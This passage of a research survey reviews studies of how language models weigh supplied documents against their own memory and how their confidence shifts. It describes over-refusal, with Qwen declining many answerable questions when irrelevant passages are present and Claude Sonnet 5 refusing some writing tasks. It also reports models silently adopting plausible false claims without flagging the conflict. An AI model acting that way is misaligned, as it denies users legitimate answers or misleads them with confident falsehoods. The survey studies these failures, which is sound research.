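| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o accepted wrong ones about twice as often as Claude Opus did. (Wu and colleagues also list a "context bias" of 30% for GPT-4o and 16% for Claude Opus, about half the rates in the table.) When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, the document supported 61% of its final answers, and 33% of its final answers were true. If GPT-4o's confidence had matched the share of answers the document supported, it would have been 28 points higher than the share that were true. In the same situation, Claude Opus's confidence would have been 27 points too low.

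All the models tested adopted a document's answer less often the further it was from their own. At the same level of distortion, Claude Opus adopted wrong answers about 30% less often than GPT-4o. But a model can reject a distorted answer without remembering the right one. GPT-4o first answered Kharkiv when asked where Ivan Rybovalov was born. When the page gave his birthplace as "Simpsonsopolis", it correctly answered Simferopol. It probably inferred this from the garbled name or the rest of the page.

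Wu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 switched less often when their first answer was more probable, as measured by the average probability of its tokens. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45 across subjects, so models switched 4 to 18 percentage points less often when the first answer's probability was 0.9 than when it was 0.5.

Bayes' rule gives a benchmark for when a model should switch. Suppose it gives its first answer a probability p and divides the rest evenly among n other answers. The source is right with probability r, and its errors fall evenly on the n false answers. If the document gives one of the other answers, the two candidates have these weights:

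document's answer: r × (1 − p)/n

first answer: p × (1 − r)/n.

The document's answer is more probable when r(1 − p) is greater than p(1 − r), where r is the probability that the source is right and p is the probability that the model's first answer is right. This simplifies to r > p, so the model should switch to the document's answer whenever the source is more reliable than its own first answer. If the model is 80% sure of its answer and the source is right 90% of the time, it should switch.

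By this standard, some of the wrong answers in the table reflect sensible reasoning. Most versions of each page in ClashEval were false, but a model given one page at a time could not have inferred that. Wu and colleagues warn that their rates do not represent ordinary use. Models should also resist large distortions more than small ones, since 300 mg is a much less plausible dose than 45 mg.

In a separate run, Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each question, which made GPT-4o more selective. It adopted wrong answers 38% of the time, down from 58%, and correct ones 87% of the time, down from 90%. Claude Opus's adoption rate fell less for wrong answers, from 29% to 24%, and more for correct ones, from 90% to 78%.

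### Newer models

More recent models still adopt plausible false answers. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 86 advanced questions in psychology, economics and health. Every model had answered each question correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. Another model wrote an encyclopedia-style article supporting the most tempting wrong option, and the five models then chose an answer and justified it in a few sentences.

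Overall, the models chose the article's answer more often than the correct one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often. The models resisted best on FaithEval, an older test whose documents make openly absurd claims. Across all the datasets, only about a third of the replies mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's memory. In psychology, the models adopted the document's answer most often and mentioned the conflict least often.

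Luo and colleagues distinguish silent adoption, in which a model gives the document's answer without comment, from flagged adoption, in which it gives the document's answer but points out the conflict. Silent adoption was more common. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict more often in the reasoning text before the reply than in the reply itself, so users who see only the reply would miss some of the warnings.

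A second experiment paired the same kinds of documents with realistic writing tasks, such as drafting a public leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. The models themselves rated plausibility, so the ratings do not show how convincing experts would find the documents. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often.

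### The three-regimes framework

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that some studies find stubborn models and others credulous ones because they test different situations, or "regimes". Each has its own main predictor of whether the model follows the document:

- **A document alone:** the quality of the document, especially whether it is coherent.
- **A document set against the model's stated answer:** how well the model knows the fact.
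- **An instruction about which source to use:** the instruction.

The tests used 450 questions from PopQA, each with a one-sentence false claim. For the question of who directed the film *Supercock*, the claim was "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." In the first situation, the claim came directly before the question. In the second, the model's own answer appeared as its previous turn, and the user then presented the claim as a new source that disagreed. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the model was told to use either only the document or only its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer.

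| Model | Document alone | After stating its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |

The instruction made a large difference for every model, and by far the largest for the three commercial ones. In the second situation, the subject's familiarity, which Jeripity Venkata measured by views of its Wikipedia page, also mattered. GPT-5.5 switched answers on 95% of questions about the least-viewed subjects and 71% of those about the most-viewed. Llama's rate fell from 85% to 54%, but Gemini's barely changed.

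The framework's account of the second situation is less certain, because the drop in switching may partly reflect the user's message, which announced that a new source disagreed. In another version, the user put everything in one message, writing "You said" followed by the model's answer, and did not mention a disagreement. GPT-5.5 switched 98% of the time in that version. Since both the conversation's layout and the warning changed, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

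Knowledge of the fact also matters when a model has not stated an answer before seeing the document. ClashEval tested this case, and the probability of the remembered answer still predicted whether the model switched to the document's answer. One likely reason the results differ is that most models in the 2026 tests adopted a lone claim almost every time, which left little room for familiarity to have an effect. Llama adopted such claims less often, for 95% of obscure subjects and 72% of well-known ones.

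Jeripity Venkata did not vary the quality of the documents, so the case that quality matters rests on earlier studies. According to the paper, models kept 47% of their answers in the study by Longpre and colleagues and gave up 96% in the study by Xie and colleagues. But Longpre and colleagues do not report the 47% figure, and their trained T5 readers were very different from chat models. Xie and colleagues provide better evidence because they gave the same chat models both kinds of passage. Document quality and instructions therefore explain much of the disagreement in the literature, but the type of model and its familiarity with the questions matter too.

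### Facts that change and facts that people dispute

A model's memory may contain more than one answer, because its training text can include several holders of the same office or rival accounts of a controversial event. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a document changes a model's answer more easily when the fact is of this kind. Their dataset has 2,500 questions about static facts, 2,495 about facts that change over time and 694 about disputed facts. They identified changing facts from edits to Wikidata, a public database, and disputed facts from words that editors of controversial Wikipedia articles had changed back and forth.

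To estimate conflict within memory, they used semantic entropy. They sampled ten answers to each question without a document and grouped those with the same meaning. If p₁ to p_V are the probabilities of the V groups, their formula is

semantic entropy ≈ −(log p₁ + … + log p_V)/V.

This formula gives zero for a single group of probability 1 and 0.69 for two equally likely groups. But it gives 1.20 for groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, even though the model is then less divided between the answers. Ordinary entropy, which weights each term by its probability, would fall from 0.69 to 0.33. So a high score on this formula can mean that the model sometimes samples a very unlikely answer, rather than that it is evenly split between two.

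The second measure, the coherent persuasion score, compares the model's answers with and without the document. It groups both sets of answers by meaning and averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their probability distributions. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If a document changed the probabilities of 1869 and 1859 from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence would be 1.76. The score measures the size of a change but not whether it is towards the document's answer. Marjanović and colleagues therefore also counted "persuaded" cases, in which the model switched to the document's answer, and "stubborn" cases, in which it kept an answer that differed from the document's.

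Static facts turned out to be the easiest to change.

| Model | Persuaded, static facts | Persuaded, changing facts | Persuaded, disputed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 78% | 61% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 52% | 63% |
| Qwen2-7B | 61% | 45% | 60% |

This is the opposite of what retrieval requires, because changing facts most often need updating. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that when a fact has had several versions, a document has to overcome several competing answers. Among changing facts, Llama-2's persuasion score tended to be lower for those with more edits (correlation −0.27). The score had almost no correlation with semantic entropy (0.003), so the model's uncertainty before reading a document did not predict how much the document would change its answers.

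The evidence is limited. All three models are small, and a correlation of −0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the score. Without a document, Llama-2 answered 13% of the static questions and 10% of the changing ones correctly, so in most cases there was no correct memory for the document to override. The formula may also partly explain why no link with entropy appeared. ClashEval, which used the probability of the first answer instead, found that models switched more often when they were less certain.

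Jeripity Venkata also tested edit counts but found that, on the PopQA questions, popularity predicted resistance to the document and the number of edits did not. Those questions mostly concern stable facts, such as who directed a film. The count also included every edit to the subject's Wikidata entry, not only edits to the fact in question. It is unclear whether larger models resist correction on facts that change over time.

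### Adopting an answer and believing it

A model that gives a document's answer may only be following instructions. ClashEval's standard prompt instructed models to answer using the retrieved context, and Xie and colleagues instructed models to answer from the evidence. With such a prompt, "1859" can mean "The guide gives 1859", and a reader can't tell whether the model would also call that date true. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-4 to use its own judgment as well, it adopted the document's answers less often, especially when its first answer had a high probability.

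The three-regimes tests are the clearest evidence that a model can give a document's answer when instructed to and still remember its own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the document's false answer every time when told to use only the document, but only 8% of the time when told to use its own knowledge with the same claim still in view.

But instructions do not explain every switch between the remembered answer and the document's. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, also told models to rely only on their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 gave its remembered answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly. Stronger or weaker wording of the instruction changed the overall scores but not this pattern. The opposite instruction was not fully effective either. Told to answer only from the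 passage, GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate when the passage implausibly contradicted its memory than when the passage agreed with it.

GPT-5.2's result looks very different from GPT-5.5's 6% in the three-regimes tests, but the tests also used different documents and instructions. GPT-5.5's document was a single sentence with a randomly chosen name, and it was given a warning that the document might contain errors. GPT-5.2 was given whole passages from datasets in which a question can have more than one acceptable answer, so some of its switches may have replaced one defensible answer with another. But the passages changed its answers even though it was instructed to ignore them.

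A model's switch to a document's answer is not enough to show that the model treats that answer as true. The model would also have to give the answer when the question plainly asks for the truth, and then rely on it in other tasks while the document remains in the context. These two tests can give conflicting results. Luo and colleagues saw cases in which a model rated a document fully plausible when asked directly, but objected to the same document when a task required using it.

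## What a supplied document does to confidence

A document can change a model's confidence as well as its answer. Confidence that a page supports an answer should be high whenever the page states it clearly, but confidence that the answer is true should follow Bayes' rule, combining the model's prior belief with the page's reliability. If a travel guide contradicts a model's memory of when the Suez Canal opened, the model should be less sure of either date than it would be of a date on which its memory and the guide agreed.

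### An early estimate of "I know"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability of answering it correctly. They called this estimate P(IK), for "I know". To build the training data, they had a model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers matched the reference answer, the target estimate was 20/30. This is a world label because the reference answers are meant to be true. The models were Anthropic's, with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters and no post-training for chat.

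On new trivia questions, the largest model's estimates were well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.86. The training questions came without documents, so Kadavath and colleagues could test how adding one would change the estimate. In their example, the question was which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The estimate was 18% for the question alone and 78% when the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before it. The average estimate for trivia questions also rose when they added a relevant article, and it rose more for short articles, in which the answer is presumably easier to find.

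Supplying a relevant article raises P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer. The article contains the true answer, so the rise makes sense whether P(IK) tracks what the context supports or what is true. Hints for maths problems distinguish these possibilities a little better. A good hint was a correct worked solution, and a bad one was one of the model's own solutions that reached a wrong answer. Bad hints raised P(IK) less than good ones, and hints from unrelated problems lowered it. Kadavath and colleagues describe the models as "partially fooled" by the bad hints. P(IK) seems to have depended both on whether the hint looked like a solution and on whether the solution was sound. But a model can check a maths hint by redoing the arithmetic, while it can check a date in a travel guide only against its memory or another source.

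They also acknowledged that their analysis did not distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say". They were thinking of future models that know things people don't, but the two also differ whenever a model reads a false page that a person wrote.

### Supporting, conflicting and irrelevant evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested chat models against Bayesian epistemology, a branch of philosophy that treats beliefs as probabilities. They started from four expectations:

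- **Confirmation:** evidence for a belief raises its probability.
- **Disconfirmation:** evidence against a belief lowers its probability.
- **Irrelevance:** unrelated evidence leaves the probability unchanged.
- **Strength:** strong evidence raises the probability more than weak evidence does.

Kim and colleagues took questions from three datasets, on school science, trivia and maths word problems, and each question had a correct supporting text. They altered these texts in five ways and measured confidence using the model's own statement, token probabilities and agreement among samples. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, commercial models from 2024 of undisclosed size. They marked answers against the datasets' reference answers, so their accuracy figures use the world label. The table shows stated confidence and accuracy for two combinations of model and dataset.

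| Text supplied | GPT-4o on science: confidence | GPT-4o on science: accuracy | GPT-3.5 on maths: confidence | GPT-3.5 on maths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% | 74.0% | 7.8% |
| Correct text | 98.6% | 91.5% | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| Correct text with about half the sentences removed | 94.8% | 82.0% | 96.0% | 66.6% |
| Correct text plus contradicting sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% | 94.9% | 77.7% |
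| Right answer reached by luck or bad reasoning | 90.2% | 88.0% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| Text for a different question | 86.1% | 70.0% | 76.5% | 6.6% |
| Every sentence replaced by a conflicting one | 87.5% | 67.5% | 93.1% | 2.3% |

Confirmation held for both GPT models. The correct text raised their confidence on every dataset and by every measure.

Conflicting documents did little to lower the models' confidence. The clearest case is GPT-3.5 on maths, in the last row. It solved few problems unaided and almost none when given conflicting solutions, yet its stated confidence rose from 74% to 93%. Its token probabilities and the agreement among its samples rose too. Across the two GPT models and three datasets, Kim and colleagues found no significant average change in stated confidence (p = 0.99), but it fell by two to five points in five of the six combinations and rose by 19 points in the sixth,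 GPT-3.5 on maths. GPT-4o's reductions were small but consistent enough to be significant on their own (p = 0.003).

The test of disconfirmation is weak because Bayes' rule applies to the probability of a fixed answer, while Kim and colleagues compared a model's confidence in whatever answer it gave. The travel guide should make 1869 less probable and 1859 more probable, so a model that switches to 1859 could report the same confidence as before without breaking the rule. The results with conflicting texts are better evidence of poor calibration, since 93% confidence in answers that are right 2% of the time is miscalibrated relative to the world, however the model arrived at it.

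A further experiment varied how much of the text was false. When conflicting sentences made up 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the worked solutions, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the maths problems was 77%, 50%, 27% and 2%, but its stated confidence fell only from 96% to 93%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 80% to 17%, while its confidence stayed between 85% and 88%. A reader could not have used the stated confidence alone to tell a solution with a few errors from one that was wrong throughout.

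Gemini's results depended on how Kim and colleagues measured confidence. Conflicting texts lowered its stated confidence by 16 points on science, 27 on trivia and 44 on maths, while its token probabilities rose slightly on all three. Perhaps its stated confidence reflected some doubt about the text and its token probabilities mainly reflected how clearly the text pointed to an answer, but the experiment can't confirm this.

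The expectation about irrelevant texts also failed. A text meant for another question usually lowered both accuracy and stated confidence. On science questions, Gemini's stated confidence dropped from 93% to 55%, although its accuracy barely changed. Texts from a different dataset, such as a maths solution attached to a science question, did less harm, apparently because text unrelated to the subject was easier for the models to ignore.

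To test the effect of evidence strength, Kim and colleagues wrote pairs of texts that all contained the correct answer to a science question but differed in the source's reputation, the level of detail, the date or the use of experiments. Stronger evidence raised stated confidence and sampling agreement, but it didn't raise token probabilities or significantly improve accuracy. Gemini, for example, stated 98% confidence with reputable sources and was right 87% of the time, while with anonymous sources it stated 82% and was right 86% of the time. Lower confidence in anonymous sources may be sensible, but it can't help in a test where those sources always give the correct answer.

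### Right answers that turn wrong

The most worrying case for calibration relative to the world is a question that a model answers correctly until it reads a false document. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, isolated such questions by asking each question with no passage, with a correct passage and with a misleading one, sampling 15 answers each time. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the misleading passages and judged whether each answer matched the reference answer, so the study also used the world label. A question counted as mostly correct if more than 60% of the answers were right and as mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were. The main models were Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-12B and Fanar1-9B, an Arabic-centred model.

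Uncertainty fell when a correct passage changed a model's answers to a question from mostly wrong to mostly correct. But when a misleading passage changed them from mostly correct to mostly wrong, uncertainty stayed low and its distribution became narrower. The effect was largest in Gemma, the biggest of the three models. In one example, Qwen first named Joe Biden as president of the United States. When given a passage saying that someone called Oliver Trump had won the 2024 election, it named him and gave its chosen words higher raw scores than before.

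These raw scores, called logits, are what a model converts into token probabilities. Zhou, Medina and Chawla calculated uncertainty from the K highest logits at each token, a₁ to a_K:

uncertainty = K / [(a₁ + 1) + … + (a_K + 1)].

With two logits of 20 and 10, the uncertainty is 2/32, or about 0.063. Adding 10 to both lowers it to 2/52, or about 0.038, but doesn't change the token probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. A fall in this measure therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model has become more confident in the ordinary sense. The published curves also cover only the most certain tokens in each answer, which may not include the name or date that matters. The study therefore shows that this kind of uncertainty didn't signal a problem, but it doesn't show what confidence the models would have stated as a percentage.

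The prompt told the models to answer strictly from the supplied sources. A model that followed this instruction when given a misleading passage would be wrong if judged by the facts and right if judged by the passage. Zhou, Medina and Chawla call the resulting errors "confidently incorrect". If the wrong answers came from the passages, as seems likely, the models' low uncertainty was appropriate for the task they were given, even though it was misleading about the facts.

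They then trained probes to predict from the models' hidden states whether an answer was correct. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a probe that averaged the states of several tokens had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen, compared with 0.59 for the average log-probability of the tokens. On trivia, the two were nearly equal (0.79 and 0.77). But this comparison used other datasets, without the misleading passages, so it doesn't show that the probes would catch the errors those passages cause.

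### Five axioms for uncertainty

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, set out how uncertainty should change when a retrieved document is added to the question. They tested seven uncertainty measures on Llama-2-chat and Mistral, two older models with 7 billion parameters. One measure is easy to interpret because it roughly counts the different answers among ten samples, so it is 1 if all ten mean the same thing.

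Almost any document lowered uncertainty. On PopQA, Llama-2's count fell from 4.25 without a document to 2.28 with an irrelevant one and 1.17 with a relevant one. Mistral's fell from 4.18 to 1.08 whether or not the document was relevant.

The five axioms specify more precisely when uncertainty should fall. In this example, the question is what Manchester United's stadium is called. The document correctly names Old Trafford in every row except the last, where it is about something else. The last column gives the average count for Llama-2 on all PopQA questions of each type.

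| Axiom | Answer without the document | Answer with the document | Uncertainty should | Different answers, without and with the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old Trafford | Old Trafford | fall | 2.03 → 1.14 |
| 2 | Wembley | Wembley | rise | 2.09 → 1.27 |
| 3 | Wembley | Old Trafford | fall | 4.73 → 1.11 |
| 4 | Old Trafford | Wembley | rise | 2.56 → 1.41 |
| 5 | Old Trafford | Old Trafford | stay about the same | 2.27 → 2.22 |

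The first axiom covers a document that supports an answer the model already had, and the third covers one that corrects a mistake. Uncertainty fell in both cases, as it should, but a measure that falls with almost any document would also pass these two tests.

The second axiom is that a model that keeps a wrong answer despite a correct document should at least become less sure of it, but Llama-2 became more sure. The fourth axiom concerns right answers that turn wrong. In these cases, all seven uncertainty measures fell, six of them significantly. Uncertainty still carried a little information about truth, since the count was higher after a switch to a wrong answer (1.41) than after a switch to a right one (1.11).

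The fifth axiom held for this measure on PopQA, but on two other datasets an irrelevant document slightly raised the count. Llama-2's large overall drop with irrelevant documents must therefore have come from questions where the document changed the answer.

Soudani and colleagues derive the third and fourth axioms from the premise that a false answer should carry more uncertainty than a true one, and they justify the other three by intuition. They also assume that the document is true, so the context label and the world label agree about any answer the document supports or contradicts. The travel guide breaks this assumption because it gives the wrong year. A model that switches from 1869 to 1859 moves from a true answer that the guide contradicts to a false one that it supports. The third axiom then requires uncertainty to fall, but the premise behind the axiom requires it to rise, so no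 single measure can satisfy both.

The assumption also affects the results. In the main test, Soudani and colleagues sorted questions into the first four types by comparing answers with the reference answers, without checking the documents' contents. Some answers that changed from right to wrong may have followed a misleading document, in which case a fall in uncertainty was correct relative to the context. A second version of the test used a classifier that detects contradictions to compare answers with the documents, and uncertainty again failed the second and fourth axioms. Both versions are somewhat noisy. For instance, the reference test required an exact match, so it could mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording.

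Their correction multiplies a model's uncertainty by a factor that depends on three scores between 0 and 1: whether the answer stayed the same (s), how well the document supports the old answer (d₁) and how well it supports the new one (d₂). With the best-performing support scorer, a fact-checking model called MiniCheck, the formula was

corrected uncertainty = (1.20 − 0.05s − 0.05d₁ − 0.90d₂) × uncertainty.

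The factor is 0.20 if the answer stays the same and has full support, and 1.15 if the model switches from a supported answer to an unsupported one. With Llama-2, the AUROC of semantic entropy, one of the seven measures, rose from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA and from 0.73 to 0.80 on trivia. The fourth axiom still failed for most of the PopQA questions it covers.

The weight of 0.90 means the correction mainly lowers uncertainty when the document supports the new answer. The correction helps predict truth better as long as most retrieved documents are right. When a model switches to the travel guide's false date, d₂ is 1 and the other two scores are 0, so the factor is 0.30 and the correction removes 70% of the uncertainty.

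### One good passage among several bad ones

Retrieval systems usually supply several passages, some of them useless or wrong. *NOVA* compared a correct passage alone with the same passage plus two bad ones of a single type. The bad passages, all written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, were either false (supporting a wrong answer), related (on the topic but without the answer) or irrelevant (about something else). The test measured the stated confidence of two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1 and a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer, which is again the world label.

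| Added to the correct passage | Change in average confidence | Drop in AUROC, Llama-3.1 | Drop in AUROC, DeepSeek-Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two false passages | little change | 9.1% | 16.1% |
| Two related passages | rise | 4.6% | 10.7% |
| Two irrelevant passages | rise | 8.6% | 15.7% |

False passages harmed calibration most, raising ECE by 31.6% for Llama-3.1 and 35.1% for the DeepSeek model. Confidence should have fallen, because passages that disagree cannot all be right. Irrelevant passages raised ECE only moderately but reduced AUROC almost as much as false ones did. They also made the models more confident, as if a longer context were evidence.

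Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They tested two models of about 7 billion parameters, a Llama model in English and a Qwen model in Chinese, and also marked answers against reference answers. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better, for confidence based on agreement among 16 samples.

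| Passages supplied | Llama, English | Qwen, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| Ten irrelevant | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| One good, nine irrelevant | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| One good, nineteen irrelevant | 0.028 | 0.075 |
| Five good, five irrelevant | 0.010 | 0.150 |

A single good passage largely repaired the scores, and ten more irrelevant ones made almost no difference.

The two findings are consistent because the studies start from different baselines. *NOVA* starts with a good passage and adds bad ones, while Zhou, Huang and colleagues start with no passage or only bad ones and add a good one. A good passage among bad ones can be worse than a good passage alone and still much better than no passage. The studies also used different kinds of bad passages. False passages hurt calibration most in *NOVA*, while the bad passages used by Zhou, Huang and colleagues resembled the question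 but did not argue for a wrong answer.

A Brier score improves when a model gets more answers right, even if its confidence is no better matched to its accuracy. With one good passage, Qwen's accuracy rose from 41% to 86%, and its Brier score fell from 0.245 to 0.079. Roughly three-quarters of that improvement came from the part of the score that depends only on accuracy, which fell from about 0.242 to 0.118.

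The repair was less reliable for stated confidence, which is the kind *NOVA* measures. With one prompt, the English Brier score was 0.445 with no passage, 0.139 with ten irrelevant passages, and 0.208 with one good passage among nine irrelevant ones.

Results from larger models suggest that some of the damage may shrink as models become more capable. When Kim and colleagues added contradicting sentences to correct maths solutions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 95% to 78%, while its confidence fell only from nearly 100% to 95%. GPT-4o was still 96% accurate, with 96% confidence. But the added contradictions were isolated sentences at the end of a complete correct solution, and those are probably easier to dismiss than two full passages that agree on the wrong answer.

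Bad passages also make models decline to answer. Without passages, Qwen refused 3% of questions, none of which it could have answered. With ten irrelevant passages, it refused 36% of all questions and about the same share of those it could have answered from memory. Zhou, Huang and colleagues call this over-refusal. The Brier scores in the table exclude refusals, so they don't account for the correct answers a user would lose because of irrelevant documents.

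### Training models to discount bad passages

*NOVA* also proposes a training method, based on three rules for what a model should do with its passages:

1. If some passages are false, answer from memory, with the confidence that memory alone would justify.
2. If some are irrelevant, answer as if they were not there.
3. If none are helpful, answer from memory.

To teach these rules, the researchers gave each model questions with a mix of good and bad passages and sampled 16 responses to each question. Before answering, the model had to judge whether each passage could answer the question and whether the passages agreed with each other. The researchers discarded responses that made wrong judgments or showed no sign of the rules. For each question, they then kept the remaining response with the best Brier score, which is better when confidence is high in a right answer or low in a wrong one.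 This left 1,945 of the 96,000 responses per model, which they used for ordinary fine-tuning.

The table averages results over four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and four datasets.

| Method | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, no training | 0.405 |
| Prompt that contains the rules, no training | 0.350 |
| Training on the answers and confidence only | 0.406 |
| Full *NOVA* training | 0.296 |

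The prompt alone therefore produced half of the improvement. Training on the same answers and confidence figures without the judgments of passages produced no improvement on average, so the models seem to have needed that intermediate step. The gains carried over to five passages per question, where ECE fell by 8 percentage points, and to passages from a real search program, where it fell by 39% of its original value. However, an ECE of about 0.3 is still poor.

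The first rule is hard to defend in general. If a correct passage and a false one disagree, the model must ignore both, even when its memory is wrong or out of date. The Bayesian benchmark for switching answers requires a model to follow a source that is more reliable than its own memory, but the rule ignores reliability. The training also doesn't cover the travel guide example. Every training example with a false passage also included the correct one, so a model could learn to detect disagreement between passages, but it was never trained on a false passage alone.

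Zhou, Huang and colleagues tried training models to refuse more sensibly and found that better refusals did not bring better calibration. One method teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong without documents. With ten irrelevant passages in the context, this method raised the share of answerable questions that Qwen refused from 36% to 68%. A second method, which includes irrelevant passages in the training contexts, lowered the share to 27%. Training with only good passages produced a model that never refused, but its overall Brier score was slightly better than the second method's, at 0.204 against 0.216.

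They then built a rule that compares a model's uncertainty with and without the passages. The first step uses both figures to judge whether the model can answer from memory or from the passages. The second step applies a refusal threshold only if the model seems unable to do either. With ten irrelevant passages and no extra training, the rule raised the share of correct answers and proper refusals to 52%, from 44% with a single threshold. The share of answerable questions that the model refused fell from 77% to 28%. Like the first rule in *NOVA*, this rule could lead a model to answer from a confident but wrong memory and disregard a page that corrects it. These figures come only from tests with irrelevant passages, so they don't measure how often that would happen.

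## Whether the source and its wording change the weight a claim gets

A model's confidence that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 should depend on who wrote the travel guide that gives this date, as the testimony calculation showed, but its confidence that the guide gives 1859 should not. Researchers can test this by keeping the claim fixed, changing only the source, and measuring how far the model's estimate moves. If the model's confidence tracks the world, its estimate should move less when the source is unreliable.

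A model can respond to a claim's source and still be poorly calibrated. It may adjust its confidence by the wrong amount, or respond to something like fame that has little to do with accuracy. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, for instance, reputable sources raised Gemini's confidence far more than its accuracy.

### Facts and hearsay

The simplest way to change a claim's source is to present it as hearsay instead of fact. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, took 240 pairs of sentences from a dataset based on photo captions. In each pair, the premise describes a scene and the hypothesis is something that may be true of it. The dataset also has sentences that make the hypothesis more likely or less likely, and Jhang chose one of each for every pair. A model first estimated the probability of the hypothesis from the premise alone. In separate calls, it estimated the probability again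 with one of the added sentences, which began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

Jhang measured how far the estimate moved in the expected direction, averaged over the two added sentences. If a model starts at 60%, rises to 80% with the strengthening sentence and falls to 35% with the weakening one, the average movement is (20 + 25)/2 = 22.5 points. The starting estimate cancels out, leaving half the difference between 80 and 35.

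The main tests covered 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings and software. Two used all 240 pairs and the rest used 120. With "you learned", the estimates moved in the expected direction in all 15 configurations, by 16 to 29 points on average. Hearsay moved them 2 to 9 points less in 13 configurations, a reduction of about a tenth to just over a third. The other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B, showed no clear difference.

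The table gives seven configurations for which Jhang also reports how often estimates moved in the wrong direction under both wordings.

| Model | Movement, "you learned" | Reduction with "someone said" | Wrong direction, "you learned" | Wrong direction, "someone said" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 points | 2.0 points | 14.6% | 17.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 16.3% | 22.1% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 9.2% | 11.7% |
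| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.6 | 4.1 | 6.2% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 5.0% | 7.9% |

Jhang draws no conclusion about whether these updates are too large or too small, because the dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should move the estimate. Even if it included reference probabilities for plain facts, the right discount for hearsay would depend on who "someone" is.

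Simple discounting would not produce the increase in wrong-way movements. If a model gave hearsay 80% of the weight of a fact, an estimate that a fact would raise from 60% to 80% would rise to 76% with hearsay. Every estimate would move less, but none would change direction. Jhang therefore describes hearsay as shifting the direction of movement as well as its size.

Some of the increase could still come from discounting combined with noise. The estimates before and after the new sentence came from independent calls, and when Jhang repeated identical prompts, Qwen3-8B's answers differed by 9.6 points on average. Noise of that size will reverse a small movement more often than a large one, but it cannot easily explain the most extreme cases. In one item about two college football players in a game, the added sentence was that the players were all 10 years old. One Gemma model's estimate fell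 from 80% to 0% when the prompt presented this as a fact. When someone had merely said it, the estimate rose to 100%, although rejecting the remark would have left it at 80%.

The models also did not discount hearsay consistently. For OLMo-2, hearsay weakened almost only the sentences supporting the hypothesis, reducing their effect from 14.4 to 4.7 points. For gpt-6.1-sol, it mainly weakened the sentences against the hypothesis, reducing their effect from 24.7 to 16.5 points.

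### Sources with a stated accuracy

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) told models how accurate a source had been, which removed the uncertainty about who "someone" is. The models had to estimate how often a coin lands heads. The prompt stated that the source's earlier reports were accurate either 95% or 55% of the time, and that the source now put the probability of heads at, say, 75%. The models gave an estimate, then another after seeing 16 tosses.

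For a benchmark, they assume that the source is right with probability r and otherwise says nothing useful. If it reports a probability s, the best estimate is

r × s + (1 − r) × 0.5.

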